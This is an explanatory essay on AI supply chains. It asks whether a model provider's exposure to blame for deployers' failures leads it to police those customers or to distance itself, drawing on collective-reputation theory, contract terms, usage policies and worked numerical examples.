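# Whether shared blame along AI supply chains creates incentives for safety

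## Who builds an AI product and how blame can spread among them

An AI supply chain is the group of firms that provide the models, computing, data, components and integration work for one AI product. Upstream firms supply inputs, and downstream firms, which are closer to the user, build on them. When the product harms someone, complaints go first to the company whose name is on it, but some of the blame may reach suppliers that never dealt with that person.

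People disagree about how the prospect of blame affects suppliers. It may lead them to police their customers by vetting, monitoring, restricting or cutting them off to prevent harm. It may lead them to distance themselves, reducing their share of the blame without reducing the chance of harm. Or it may be too weak to change much.

### One chatbot, five firms

Hearthline, an invented retailer, sells gas heaters and runs a support chatbot on its website. A customer writes that a new heater smells, and the chatbot replies that a smell is normal for the first few days. The customer leaves the heater on, the smell turns out to be gas, and the house burns. Five firms had a part in producing the chatbot's reply.

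The chip designer sold the processors the model runs on. It knows who bought them and roughly how many, but nothing about the conversation about the heater. It can change its next design, update its software and refuse future orders, but it usually can't turn off processors already in someone else's data centre.

The cloud host rents out those processors. It can see the account holder, the bill and the volume of traffic, but contracts and encryption usually prevent it from seeing the content. It can suspend the account, which would stop the chatbot and everything else the customer runs there, but it can't reword a single bad answer.

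The next firm in the chain is the model provider, which trains a general AI model and sells access to it or releases its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run). A provider that sells access processes every question and answer on servers it owns or rents, and can keep records as far as its contracts allow. It can retrain the model, add a filter or revoke Hearthline's access. Its changes also reach customers who did not ask for them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an upstream update may break a downstream firm's product in ways that firm cannot reverse.

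A provider that releases its model's weights does not see users' conversations and cannot recall the model. Released weights are too widely used to treat as a side case. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models with released weights drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. OpenRouter handles only part of all AI use, so the share may differ elsewhere.

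The integrator combines a model with other software, data or hardware for a deployer, or is itself the deployer. In this case, the integrator wrote the chatbot's standing instructions, connected it to Hearthline's manuals and set the rule for handing a conversation to a human. It can usually read the logs and change any of these within hours, but it cannot change how the provider trained the model. The fault could easily be the integrator's. For example, the software may have fetched the manual's page on the harmless smell of new paint, which the model then repeated accurately.

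Hearthline is the deployer, the firm that offers the AI product to users under its own name. It learns of the fire first and can take the chatbot off its website in minutes, but fixing the chatbot is harder. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned British regulators that some companies serving customers directly would lack the power, access or capability to address every risk, and would need a way to pass problems up to the supplier best placed to fix them.

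Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use a similar chatbot as their example and observe that each firm can generally see and control only the part it manages. Real chains can be longer than Hearthline's. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, record that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business, so a provider's model may reach firms that buy it from another company.

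### How many layers, and how few firms

Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the chain slightly differently. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, they count at least five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Hearthline and its integrator both belong to the applications layer, while the data firms did their work before the retailer considered buying a chatbot. *The geography of AI firms* (2026), a working paper from the same bank, sorts 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies into these layers.

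Frost and colleagues found from annual filings that the big listed American AI companies each worked in two layers of the supply chain on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. The same company might host Hearthline's chatbot, sell Hearthline the model and run a competing assistant. "Upstream" therefore describes a firm's role in one particular product, and the same firm can be upstream in one scandal and downstream in another.

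Akimitsu measures how concentrated each layer is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market split 50, 30 and 20 scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Part of the chain | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models (OpenRouter) | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
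| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (one firm) | 8,100 |
| AI processors | 86% (one firm) | no figure |

Akimitsu compiled these figures as of July 2026, and the processor share is an analysts' estimate. The cloud share has since fallen slightly. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports 26 percent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google in the third quarter of 2026, or 61 together. Ownership of the machines is more concentrated than the rental market suggests. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

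Cen and colleagues counted relationships instead of sales. They used a language model to extract supply deals, investments and partnerships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80 percent of the recorded ties between companies. Computing hardware was the most concentrated part of the network, followed by models and then data.

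That seems to conflict with Akimitsu's finding that models are the least concentrated layer, but the two measure different things. Akimitsu looked at usage on one platform, where customers can switch models easily. Cen and colleagues began their search from 36 large model providers, so they were bound to find those firms at the centre of many deals. Neither measures a provider's share of all deployed AI products, which would be the most useful number here.

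Concentration probably exposes suppliers to more blame while also protecting them from its effects. A provider with thousands of deployers can be blamed for the worst conduct of any of them. But a supplier that customers cannot replace may attract plenty of blame without losing business. On these figures, that protection should be strongest for chips and weakest for models.

### What the provider can lose

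The deployer's losses are the easiest to document. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language-model applications, found that reputational damage was the most common harm to the deployer. Roughly a fifth of those cases had severe consequences, and the deployer often took the system offline, as happened with chatbots at the parcel company DPD's British arm and at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville.

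The model provider's losses are more mixed. After the Hearthline fire, it might lose money in four different ways, which people tend to group together as "blame".

Reputational spillover is a loss of trust that one firm suffers because of another firm's failure. For example, a hospital that was about to buy the provider's model reads about the fire and chooses a competitor. Strictly, this is spillover only if the model was not at fault. Otherwise, the provider lost the sale through its own failure. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the provider deserves the blame, because traceability (their ability to find out which firm in the chain caused a failure) is poor.

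Legal liability is an obligation to pay damages or penalties that a court or regulator can enforce. A company can incur it without losing trust, for instance through an unpublicized settlement, and the hospital can stop using the company's product without anyone filing a lawsuit.

Demand contagion is the loss a supplier suffers when its customer sells less after a failure, whether or not anyone blames the supplier. For example, Hearthline switches off the chatbot and stops paying for the model. These losses can occur even when no one is at fault. Akimitsu cites research that traced the damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake both up and down supply chains.

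The direct cost of repair is the engineers' time, the new tests and any refunds. The provider would pay it even if it fixed the fault in secret.

These losses create different incentives. A provider can reduce its share of the blame by keeping its name off Hearthline's website, but this doesn't protect it from demand contagion, since Hearthline's payments stop either way. Lost sales therefore give a provider some reason to care whether its customers fail, even when no outsider has heard of the provider. The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the customer's account, and a small retailer's account would not justify spending much on supervision.

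### Three directions of spread

Blame can travel up or down the chain. It travels up when a failure in a customer's product damages the model provider's reputation, and down when a scandal at the provider damages the companies that build on its model. Some suppliers foresee being blamed for their customers' products. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose, reproduces a passage from a Microsoft annual report. The passage warns that AI products Microsoft might "enable or offer" may harm its brand if they prove controversial for their effect on human rights, privacy or employment. "Enable" is broad enough to cover products that other firms sell. Companies write such passages to warn investors of what might happen, so this one is evidence that Microsoft had considered the risk, but weak evidence of how large the risk is.

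Blame can also spread to rivals. Shoppers who read about Hearthline may stop trusting other heater companies' support chatbots, including those that were tested properly. When buyers cannot tell such firms apart, the firms share a collective reputation. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), customers can observe the reputation of a firm or an industry more easily than the quality of a particular product, which allows firms that take fewer precautions to benefit from their competitors' higher standards. If buyers can tell the firms apart, a rival may instead gain Hearthline's customers.

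At its widest, blame spreads to a whole technology. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites earlier work in which people generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than they did from one human's failure to other humans. Its own two experiments examine whether moral judgements spread in the same way. The first tested whether attitudes towards a single chatbot carried over to chatbots in general, with human personal assistants as the comparison. The Microsoft passage also says that questionable data practices by the company "or others" could make people less willing to accept AI.

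Only upward spread harms a firm that has a contract it can use against Hearthline. Outward spread harms every AI firm a little, including rivals with no such contract, however carefully they behaved, so it gives them only a weak reason to be careful.

### From blame to safer conduct

For spillover to give an upstream firm a reason to make products safer, four things must all be true.

1. Outsiders link the firm to the failure. Someone has to learn whose model was inside Hearthline's chatbot, and care.
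2. The link costs the firm something. Customers leave, investors sell, recruits go elsewhere or regulators start asking questions. Angry headlines alone do not count.
3. The firm can reduce the harm. A provider that sells access could test for gas-safety questions or require a handover to a human. A provider that released its weights two years ago has far fewer options.
4. Reducing harm pays better than reducing its share of the blame. If a clause forbidding Hearthline to name its supplier costs almost nothing and works, careful supervision has to beat that, a comparison that economists can turn into a formal condition.

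The argument depends on all four steps. If each has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone could find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. For the same reason, evidence on a single step cannot settle whether the conclusion is true. Studies of car recalls, food contamination and AI failures seldom test more than one or two of the steps at a time.

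### How an event study works

Much of the evidence on whether the link costs a firm anything comes from share prices. An event study estimates the effect of news on a firm from the gap between its actual and expected share return around the date of the news. Suppose the model provider is a listed company whose shares, over the past year, have tended to move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. On the day of the fire report the market falls 0.5 percent, so the expected return is −0.6 percent. The shares actually fall 2.6 percent, which leaves a gap, called the abnormal return, of −2.0 percent. If the next day's abnormal return is −0.3 percent, the two-day total is −2.3 percent, or a loss of $1.15 billion for a company worth $50 billion.

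One such result proves little, because share prices also move by chance. If the shares typically stray 1.5 percent a day from their expected return, their two-day total typically strays about 2.1 percent without any news, so a result of −2.3 percent is unremarkable. Researchers therefore average over many events. Across 50 unrelated failures, the typical error of the average falls to about 0.3 percent, so an average drop of 2.3 percent would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

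The method also does not separate the four losses described above, because lost trust, expected lawsuits, lost sales and repair bills all lower the share price. Comparing the supplier of the suspect part with firms that sell the same customer something unrelated partly solves this. If their shares fall equally, demand contagion is the likelier explanation, but a larger fall for the suspect supplier may reflect blame, legal risk or repair costs. The method also works only for companies with publicly traded shares. Frost and colleagues listed OpenAI and Anthropic as private companies in February 2026, so it could not be used for two of the most prominent model providers. At a company the size of Microsoft, it would take a very serious failure of one customer's chatbot to move the share price at all.

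## The view that shared blame makes providers police their customers

On the optimistic view, blame that travels up the chain reaches a model provider with both a reason and the means to act on it. Hearthline runs one chatbot and may never have another serious accident, but its provider sells to thousands of deployers and can expect a few of them to cause serious harm every year. Each time, reporters may name the provider. The provider also has a contract with the deployer, engineers who understand the AI model and, if it hosts the model itself, a record of the conversation.

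Economists have studied a similar problem in fast-food chains, where many owners trade under one name. The most relevant theory is in *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2023.

### Many products under one name

Nocke and Strausz imagine several separate markets, each with one product. A global player helps make the product in every market, alongside a local player who works only there. The product is good only if both make an effort in that market, and effort costs money. Buyers cannot observe the effort, and they cannot observe the quality before they buy. They rely on reports about how products performed last time, and some of those reports are wrong.

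The players work because they fear losing future sales. After bad reports, buyers may stop buying for good, which Nocke and Strausz call a market breakdown. A player makes the effort if

(rise in the chance of breakdown if the player shirks) × (today's value of the player's future profits) ≥ (cost of the effort).

Since reports can be wrong, a breakdown sometimes happens even though everybody worked hard. Any arrangement that relies on the threat of a breakdown will produce some of these false alarms, so the best one deters shirking with as few of them as possible.

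If each product has its own name, buyers look only at reports from their own market, but if all the products share a name, buyers know only how many good reports the whole brand received. Nocke and Strausz prove that the best rule under a shared name is a threshold, where buyers in every market stop buying if too few products get good reports and otherwise keep buying.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of pooling reports. One provider supplies three deployers, each of which sells one chatbot. A chatbot gets a bad report 10 percent of the time if the provider and its deployer were both careful, and 90 percent of the time if either was careless. If each chatbot has its own name, one bad report ends its sales, but if they share a name, two or more bad reports end sales of all three.

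| Chance that a chatbot loses its buyers | Everyone careful | One deployer careless | Provider careless everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate names | 10% | 90% (its own chatbot) | 90% |
| Shared name | 2.8% | 17.2% | 97.2% |

The shared name benefits the provider. False alarms become rarer, because two chatbots seldom look bad by accident at the same time, and if every deployer is careless, the provider's ruin becomes almost certain. For a deployer, carelessness raised the chance of ruin by 80 percentage points under its own name, but raises it by only 14.4 points under the shared name, because the other two chatbots will probably get good reports, which protect it. The deployer can therefore free-ride, saving effort while relying on the other deployers' good conduct.

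The provider could also cut corners for just one deployer. That raises the chance of breakdown by the same 14.4 points, but the provider would be risking its income from three chatbots to save effort on one, so the deterrence is three times as large, or 43.2 points. That is less than 80, but false alarms have fallen by a larger proportion. The provider now faces about 15 points of deterrence for each point of false alarm (43.2 ÷ 2.8), compared with 8 under separate names. For the deployer, this ratio drops from 8 to about 5.

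In general, Nocke and Strausz find that a shared name is at least as good as separate ones if only the global player's effort is costly. In that case, with reasonably patient players, the losses from false alarms disappear as the number of markets grows. If only the local players' effort is costly, separate names are at least as good. When effort is costly for both sides, a shared name can do better only if the local players receive more than their proportional share of the revenue, which gives them more to lose. Even then, the brand can no longer sustain good quality beyond a certain size.

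Greater patience raises that maximum without limit, but it doesn't eliminate free-riding. In one of Nocke and Strausz's illustrations, reports are wrong a third of the time and effort costs a fifth of the price. By their formulas, a product with a price of 1 would yield 0.8 per period if nobody needed deterring, but yields 0.6 under its own name. If local players bear half the cost of effort, the best possible shared brand raises the yield to 0.7.

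Some earlier theories had only global players, so there was no free-riding. Others, including Jean Tirole's from 1996, had only local players, which left out the firm most likely to do any policing. A shared name can still help without such a firm. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, studied two firms that buyers cannot tell apart. In the long run, each firm is tempted to free-ride on the other's investment, but in the short run, the shared name reduces the temptation to exploit a good reputation by lowering quality. Which effect is stronger depends on buyers' initial beliefs and the kind of information they get.

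### From franchises to AI models

Nocke and Strausz apply their theory to franchising and licensing because those businesses have the same structure. A franchisor may supply the beef and the advertising for every restaurant, while each restaurant's owner controls only its kitchen. An owner who skimps on cleaning keeps the savings, but every restaurant in the chain shares the lost business.

Their main example is a 2014 German scandal, in which an undercover report exposed poor hygiene at Burger King restaurants in Cologne. Burger King tried to blame the individual restaurants, but German consumers blamed the company. American judges have described the same mechanism. In a 1977 case about Kentucky Fried Chicken, the court observed that a customer unhappy with one restaurant will probably hold it against all of them. In a 1971 case about the chain Chicken Delight, the court wrote that a company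 that licenses its name has a duty to the public to make sure the name still means what it should when other firms use it. On that reading, the law requires the owner of a shared name to police the firms that use it.

The model provider resembles the franchisor because its AI model goes into every deployer's product, while each deployer affects only its own. The assumption that quality needs effort from both provider and deployer also fits reasonably well, because good training cannot make up for a chatbot fetching the wrong page of the manual, and careful integration can only partly make up for a bad model.

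The comparison with franchising is weakest when it comes to names. A Burger King restaurant has the franchisor's brand over its door, but the chatbot on Hearthline's website carries Hearthline's name rather than the model provider's. Anthropic's commercial terms, for instance, let customers use its services to power products they offer to their own users. People who don't know that three chatbots run on the same AI model can't pool their experiences to judge that model.

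Pooling is more plausible among the provider's own potential customers, such as the hospital that reads about the fire while choosing a model. These buyers matter more to the provider than Hearthline's shoppers, but they are also better informed and may work out that the integrator was at fault. Nocke and Strausz acknowledge this possibility with the example of airlines that learned of problems at Boeing's Charleston assembly line and refused to take aircraft built there. A local reputation of that kind would put the blame back on the deployer and weaken the provider's reason to act.

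The number of deployers is another difficulty for this view. The theory assumes identical markets and sets an upper limit on how many of them one name can cover. A model provider has thousands of deployers that differ in almost every way, and may well be past that limit. If so, its good name gives deployers no reason to be careful.

The most serious gap for the optimistic view is that nobody in the theory polices anyone else. The global player chooses whether to work hard, but it never inspects or expels a local player. Nocke and Strausz leave monitoring within the brand to future research. Their result therefore supports the narrower claim that pooled blame gives a provider a strong reason to do its own part well.

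This argument extends fairly naturally to policing. If a product is good only when both sides make an effort, a careless deployer wastes the provider's effort. The provider has more at stake in the combined result than its deployers do, so it should look for ways to make them careful. It could leave them a larger share of the revenue, as the theory recommends. It could also do more of the safety work itself. Nocke and Strausz argue that under a shared name the global player should take over some tasks that local players could do more cheaply, and suggest that Amazon's storage and shipping service for merchants may be an example. A provider that builds one filter for questions about gas leaks, instead of trusting every retailer to write its own, would follow the same logic. The provider could also vet and monitor its customers to reduce free-riding.

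### When policing pays

Whether a provider takes that step depends on what policing costs and how much blame it avoids. A simple condition sets these against each other for one customer over one year. It is an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Policing pays if

e·p·s·L > c + u·M

where

- p is the chance that the customer's product fails seriously,
- L is the loss the provider would suffer if it took all the blame,
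- s is the share of the blame that actually reaches it,
- e is the fraction of failures that policing prevents,
- c is the cost of policing,
- u is the chance that the customer leaves because of it, and
- M is the provider's margin on that customer.

Suppose that p is 1 percent, L is $50 million and s is 0.2. Without policing, the provider can expect to lose 0.01 × 0.2 × $50 million = $100,000 a year to blame for this customer's failures. If policing prevents half of them (e = 0.5), the provider saves an expected $50,000 a year. Policing costs $20,000 and carries a 10 percent chance of losing a customer worth $200,000, which adds an expected cost of $20,000. The provider polices because the $50,000 saving exceeds the $40,000 total cost.

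Policing is worthwhile for the provider only by a narrow margin. With everything else unchanged, it stops being worthwhile if the provider's share of the blame falls below 16 percent or the chance of the customer leaving rises above 15 percent. Nobody has measured either number closely enough to say whether a typical provider is above or below these thresholds.

The condition is more useful for comparing customers. If p were 5 percent, policing would save $250,000, and the provider should readily do it. Once p passes 2 percent, the blame the provider can expect without policing exceeds the $200,000 margin, so it should drop a customer whose behaviour it cannot improve.

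By contrast, a small customer might have a margin of $2,000 and a one in 10,000 chance of serious failure. Policing that customer would save $500 a year, too little to justify a $20,000 review by staff. An automated check that costs $50 and again carries a 10 percent risk of losing the customer would have a total cost of $250, so it would be worth running. A provider that followed the condition would run cheap automated checks on every customer and reserve staff reviews for a few large or risky accounts.

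The condition understates the benefit of policing because it leaves out the fact that a customer who leaves can no longer embarrass the provider. Counting this would add $5,000 to the benefit in the first example. But the condition may also overstate the case for policing, because it compares policing only with doing nothing. A provider might find a cheaper way to reduce s.

### The levers of a hosted model

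The value of e depends on what a provider can do to a customer. A provider that hosts its own model has four main options, which address different kinds of failure.

The first is a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to developers who build on its models, customers who access them through cloud providers or authorised resellers, and end users of products that incorporate them. Its terms therefore cover both Hearthline and the person typing a question about a heater. A policy prevents little unless someone enforces it, but it gives the provider a contractual reason to act later.

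At sign-up, before any harm occurs, a provider can ask who a customer is and what it intends to build, and can demand more evidence for risky uses. These checks are best at catching people with bad intentions, so Hearthline, a genuine retailer with an ordinary plan for a support chatbot, would pass.

Traffic monitoring has a better chance of catching carelessness. The policy text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* says that a safeguards team will use detection and monitoring to enforce the rules, and that the company may block or modify a model's outputs when inputs break them. Changing outputs doesn't require the deployer's cooperation, so a provider that noticed people asking retail chatbots about smells from gas appliances could add a safety warning to every such answer. It would still lack context, because the conversation may not reveal which heater the customer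 owns or what the manual says.

Suspension is the bluntest sanction. The same text allows Anthropic to throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access, and OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy in 2025. Suspension may be most useful as a threat. A deployer that free-rides on the provider's reputation has little to fear from the public, but the provider can still switch off its product. That threat can restore some of the deterrence that Nocke and Strausz's local players lose under a shared name.

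Releasing the weights removes most of these levers, because people can then use the model without going through interfaces that the developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, defines the difference between closed and open-weight models this way. The Decoder counts an open-weight model's privacy, and the provider's inability to change it or shut it down, among its advantages for users, but each of these takes a lever away from the provider. Because the provider can't monitor traffic or suspend access, its usage policy becomes a licence whose breaches it will rarely discover.

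A provider can still act before release by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by not publishing the weights. Refusal training isn't fully reliable, since users can modify the model they download, and some providers don't try very hard. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that evaluators gave it. If the provider of a released model could prevent only 5 percent of failures instead of half, the benefit of policing would fall from $50,000 to $5,000. Even if that provider bore the full blame, its customers might not behave any differently.

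### Whether customers would leave

One objection is that customers who dislike supervision will go elsewhere. Many could switch to open-weight models, which are already popular, as Akimitsu's OpenRouter figures showed. A customer who runs such a model on its own machines has no provider watching it.

How much a customer gives up by switching to an open-weight model has become fairly easy to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when publicly available closed models first matched the scores of open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that unreleased closed models may be further ahead, but customers cannot buy those.

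Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests may overstate the performance of open-weight models. None of these estimates exceeds a year. Customers who left a provider in the days of Llama 2, an early open-weight model, gave up far more performance. On an average of four tests compiled by SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

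A three-month gap would matter to a firm whose product depends on having the best model available, but it would hardly matter to Hearthline, because answering questions about heaters is very repetitive work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concluded that either an open or a closed model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and it put the price of the best open-weight model at 60 percent of the leading closed model's. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work.

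The objection is therefore stronger for customers who are more likely to leave. If a firm that needs the best model has only a 2 percent chance of leaving, the cost of policing it in the earlier example falls to $24,000, well below the $50,000 benefit. If a company running an ordinary support chatbot has a 30 percent chance of leaving, the cost rises to $80,000, which exceeds the benefit.

In hacking, a customer gives up more by switching to an open model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months for October 2026, while AISI measured four to seven months for two recent open models. This supports the optimistic view a little, because misuse of a model's hacking skills could do a great deal of damage. Legitimate security firms have a good reason to stay with their provider and accept supervision, but criminals may be satisfied with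 an older model that refuses nothing.

There are also reasons to think u is often small. Moving to another supplier means rewriting instructions and repeating tests, and most deployers would never notice an automated check they always passed. Rival closed providers face the same kind of blame, so a customer who leaves one may find similar rules at the next. But monitoring often requires a provider to keep some customer data, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model among several reasons why the company's revenue grew by only 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The others include unpopular models and a strong competitor, so this is only a hint that supervision can reduce sales.

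Departures also affect safety in a way the provider's accounts don't show, because customers who leave can still cause failures. Suppose 100 customers like the one in the example together cause one serious failure a year. If ten leave and the provider halves the risk from the rest, the expected number of failures falls from 1 to 0.55, because the ten who left are as dangerous as before. If those ten are instead the careless ones and account for half of the total risk, the expected number falls only to 0.75. The provider, which no longer takes any blame for those ten, would see its own expected failures drop to 0.25 and might reasonably conclude that its policy had worked very well.

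## The view that shared blame makes providers keep their distance

A provider that fears blame for its customers' failures can also try to reduce its share of the blame. In the formula for policing, the provider's expected yearly loss over one customer is p·s·L, where p is the chance of a serious failure and s is the provider's share of the blame. Policing lowers p and distancing lowers s. Halving either one halves the provider's expected loss, but halving s does not reduce the risk to the people a failure would harm.

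### The cheaper way to cut the loss

In the earlier example, the provider could expect to lose $100,000 a year to blame for one customer's failures. Policing halved that loss at a cost of $40,000, for a net gain of $10,000. Suppose the provider instead spends $10,000 on contract terms and public relations, and this cuts its share of the blame from 0.2 to 0.05. Its expected loss falls by $75,000 to $25,000, for a net gain of $65,000, but the customer's product is as dangerous as before.

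| What the provider does | Cost | Expected blame | Total | Chance of serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1% |
| Policing | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 | 0.5% |
| Distancing | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | 1% |
| Both | $50,000 | $12,500 | $62,500 | 0.5% |

Distancing takes away the provider's reason to police. Once distancing has cut its expected blame to $25,000, policing would cost $40,000 and save only $12,500 by halving that blame.

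Keeping its distance can remove a provider's incentive to police even if it lowers the provider's share of the blame only modestly. In the example, policing stopped being worthwhile once that share fell below 16 percent, so a cut from 20 percent to 15 would be enough.

Distancing also costs less per customer as the provider grows, because a lawyer can write one set of terms for everybody. For the small customer in the earlier example, an automated check that cost $250 in total was worth running. Standard terms that cut s to 0.05 would reduce its benefit from $500 to $125, so the provider would stop running it.

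All these numbers are invented, and the cut to 0.05 is a generous assumption. The pessimistic view depends on whether a provider can reduce its share of the blame that much for $10,000.

### Terms that put safety on the customer

Providers distance themselves most visibly through contracts. If Hearthline had bought its model under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, Hearthline would be solely responsible for how it used the model's answers and for checking that they were accurate enough for its purpose. OpenAI would supply the service "as is", with no guarantee of accurate content.

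If the owner of the burnt house sued OpenAI over the chatbot, Hearthline would have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs under a promise called an indemnity, which covers outsiders' claims related to any application the customer has built. If Hearthline had its own claim against OpenAI, the agreement would usually cap it at what Hearthline had paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. A retailer that had spent $30,000 on the model in that time could recover at most $30,000, whatever the fire cost it. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so it would not limit what Hearthline owed OpenAI for the homeowner's lawsuit.

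According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes the same twelve-month cap among its main provisions.

OpenAI also promises to indemnify customers if an outsider alleges that its services infringe intellectual property. Its *Service Terms* extend this to what the model produces for business customers, except where the customer knew or should have known of the problem. The May 2025 agreement contains no matching promise for a wrong answer about gas. The likeliest explanation is that big companies worried about copyright lawsuits could refuse to buy without protection, which suggests that customers with enough bargaining power can shift some risk back up the supply chain.

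These terms offer limited protection from blame. The homeowner never signed the agreement, so it cannot by itself prevent a lawsuit against OpenAI. It mainly determines which company pays in the end, and the retailer's indemnity is worth nothing if the retailer is bankrupt.

Terms that distance the provider by putting responsibility on the customer can still reduce harm when the customer is able to fix the fault. If Hearthline knows it will pay for wrong answers, it has a good reason to test the chatbot on questions about gas, and it knows its heaters better than OpenAI does. Such terms do little when the fault lies in the model, which Hearthline cannot retrain. They are also common throughout the software business, so their presence is weak evidence that fear of blame produced them.

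### Staying out of sight

A provider can also make it harder for anyone to connect it with the failure. Under the publicity clause in the May 2025 agreement, neither company may use the other's name or logo in its marketing, or make public statements about their relationship, without written permission. Companies have ordinary reasons to control the use of their trademarks, but someone who reads about the fire in a newspaper may never learn whose model was involved. Selling through a cloud company or another reseller puts another company between the provider and the public.

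A provider can also avoid learning how its service is used by not asking what the customer is building, keeping no records of conversations, or designing the service so that its staff cannot read them. If something goes wrong, it can truthfully say it did not know. Customers often want these practices for privacy, so the provider's motive is hard to judge from outside.

After a failure, the provider can say that the customer misused the product, and a usage policy supports that claim even if nobody has ever enforced it. A broader policy makes it more likely that the customer broke some part of it, so a provider that cared only about reducing its share of the blame would write a sweeping policy and spend nothing on monitoring. Outsiders can therefore look at spending on enforcement to judge whether a provider is policing its customers or distancing itself from them. Such spending is much harder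 to explain as distancing than a long list of prohibited uses, which is compatible with either.

Finally, the provider can end its contract with a customer that starts to look risky, without fixing the product. The provider's share of the blame for later failures then falls to almost nothing, while the customer switches to another model within weeks and carries on. Ending a contract can equally be a form of policing, if it takes a dangerous product off the market or frightens other customers into being careful. Telling the two apart requires knowing what happens to the product afterwards, which the public seldom finds out.

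### The penalty for having looked

Refusing to review a product is attractive partly because a review can hurt the provider later. Suppose the provider reviews Hearthline's chatbot, asks for some changes and approves it, and the house burns anyway. The review is now evidence that a reporter can use to show the provider had examined the product, and a lawyer can ask why the provider didn't notice the problem with gas. Without the review, the provider would have been one distant supplier among several.

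In the example, suppose s stays at 0.2 if the provider never inspected the product but rises to 0.35 if it did and a failure still occurred. Policing halves the chance of failure to 0.5 percent, so the expected blame is 0.005 × 0.35 × $50 million = $87,500. That is only $12,500 less than the original $100,000, and policing costs $40,000. The provider therefore loses $27,500 a year by policing, although policing prevents as many fires as before.

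Writing s′ for the share of blame after an inspection, the condition for policing becomes

p·L·(s − (1 − e)·s′) > c + u·M

where e is still the fraction of failures that policing prevents, and the right-hand side is still its total cost. With the example's other numbers unchanged, policing pays only if s′ is below 0.24. Alternatively, if s′ is 0.35, policing has to prevent about two thirds of failures instead of half. The penalty therefore falls hardest on mediocre inspections. A provider that could catch nearly everything would rarely have to explain a failure it had missed, but few providers can promise that about a customer's product they only partly understand.

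Being seen not to look might also harm a provider. If the public or a court would blame it just as much for ignoring an obvious danger as for knowing about it, then knowing carries no extra penalty. The incentive to keep a distance depends on how much more blame a provider would face for knowing than for not knowing.

### How safety becomes someone else's job

Distancing can be a provider's calculated choice, but it can also grow out of the way engineers divide their work. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included staff of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts,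 paid services and referrals. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

The participants readily agreed that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought that someone else in the chain should prevent it. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes ended up as gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain had built translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had made it, and he thought the client who put the service into use was ultimately responsible for biased translations. Further downstream, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients worried that flaws would look bad for his firm, but was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

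Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages programmers to treat everything outside the part they are working on as someone else's responsibility. Growth in the number of clients has a similar effect. One participant knew all of his project's current clients but expected to lose track once there were 10,000. Another participant had no work time set aside for responsible AI, and no superior had told him to worry about it.

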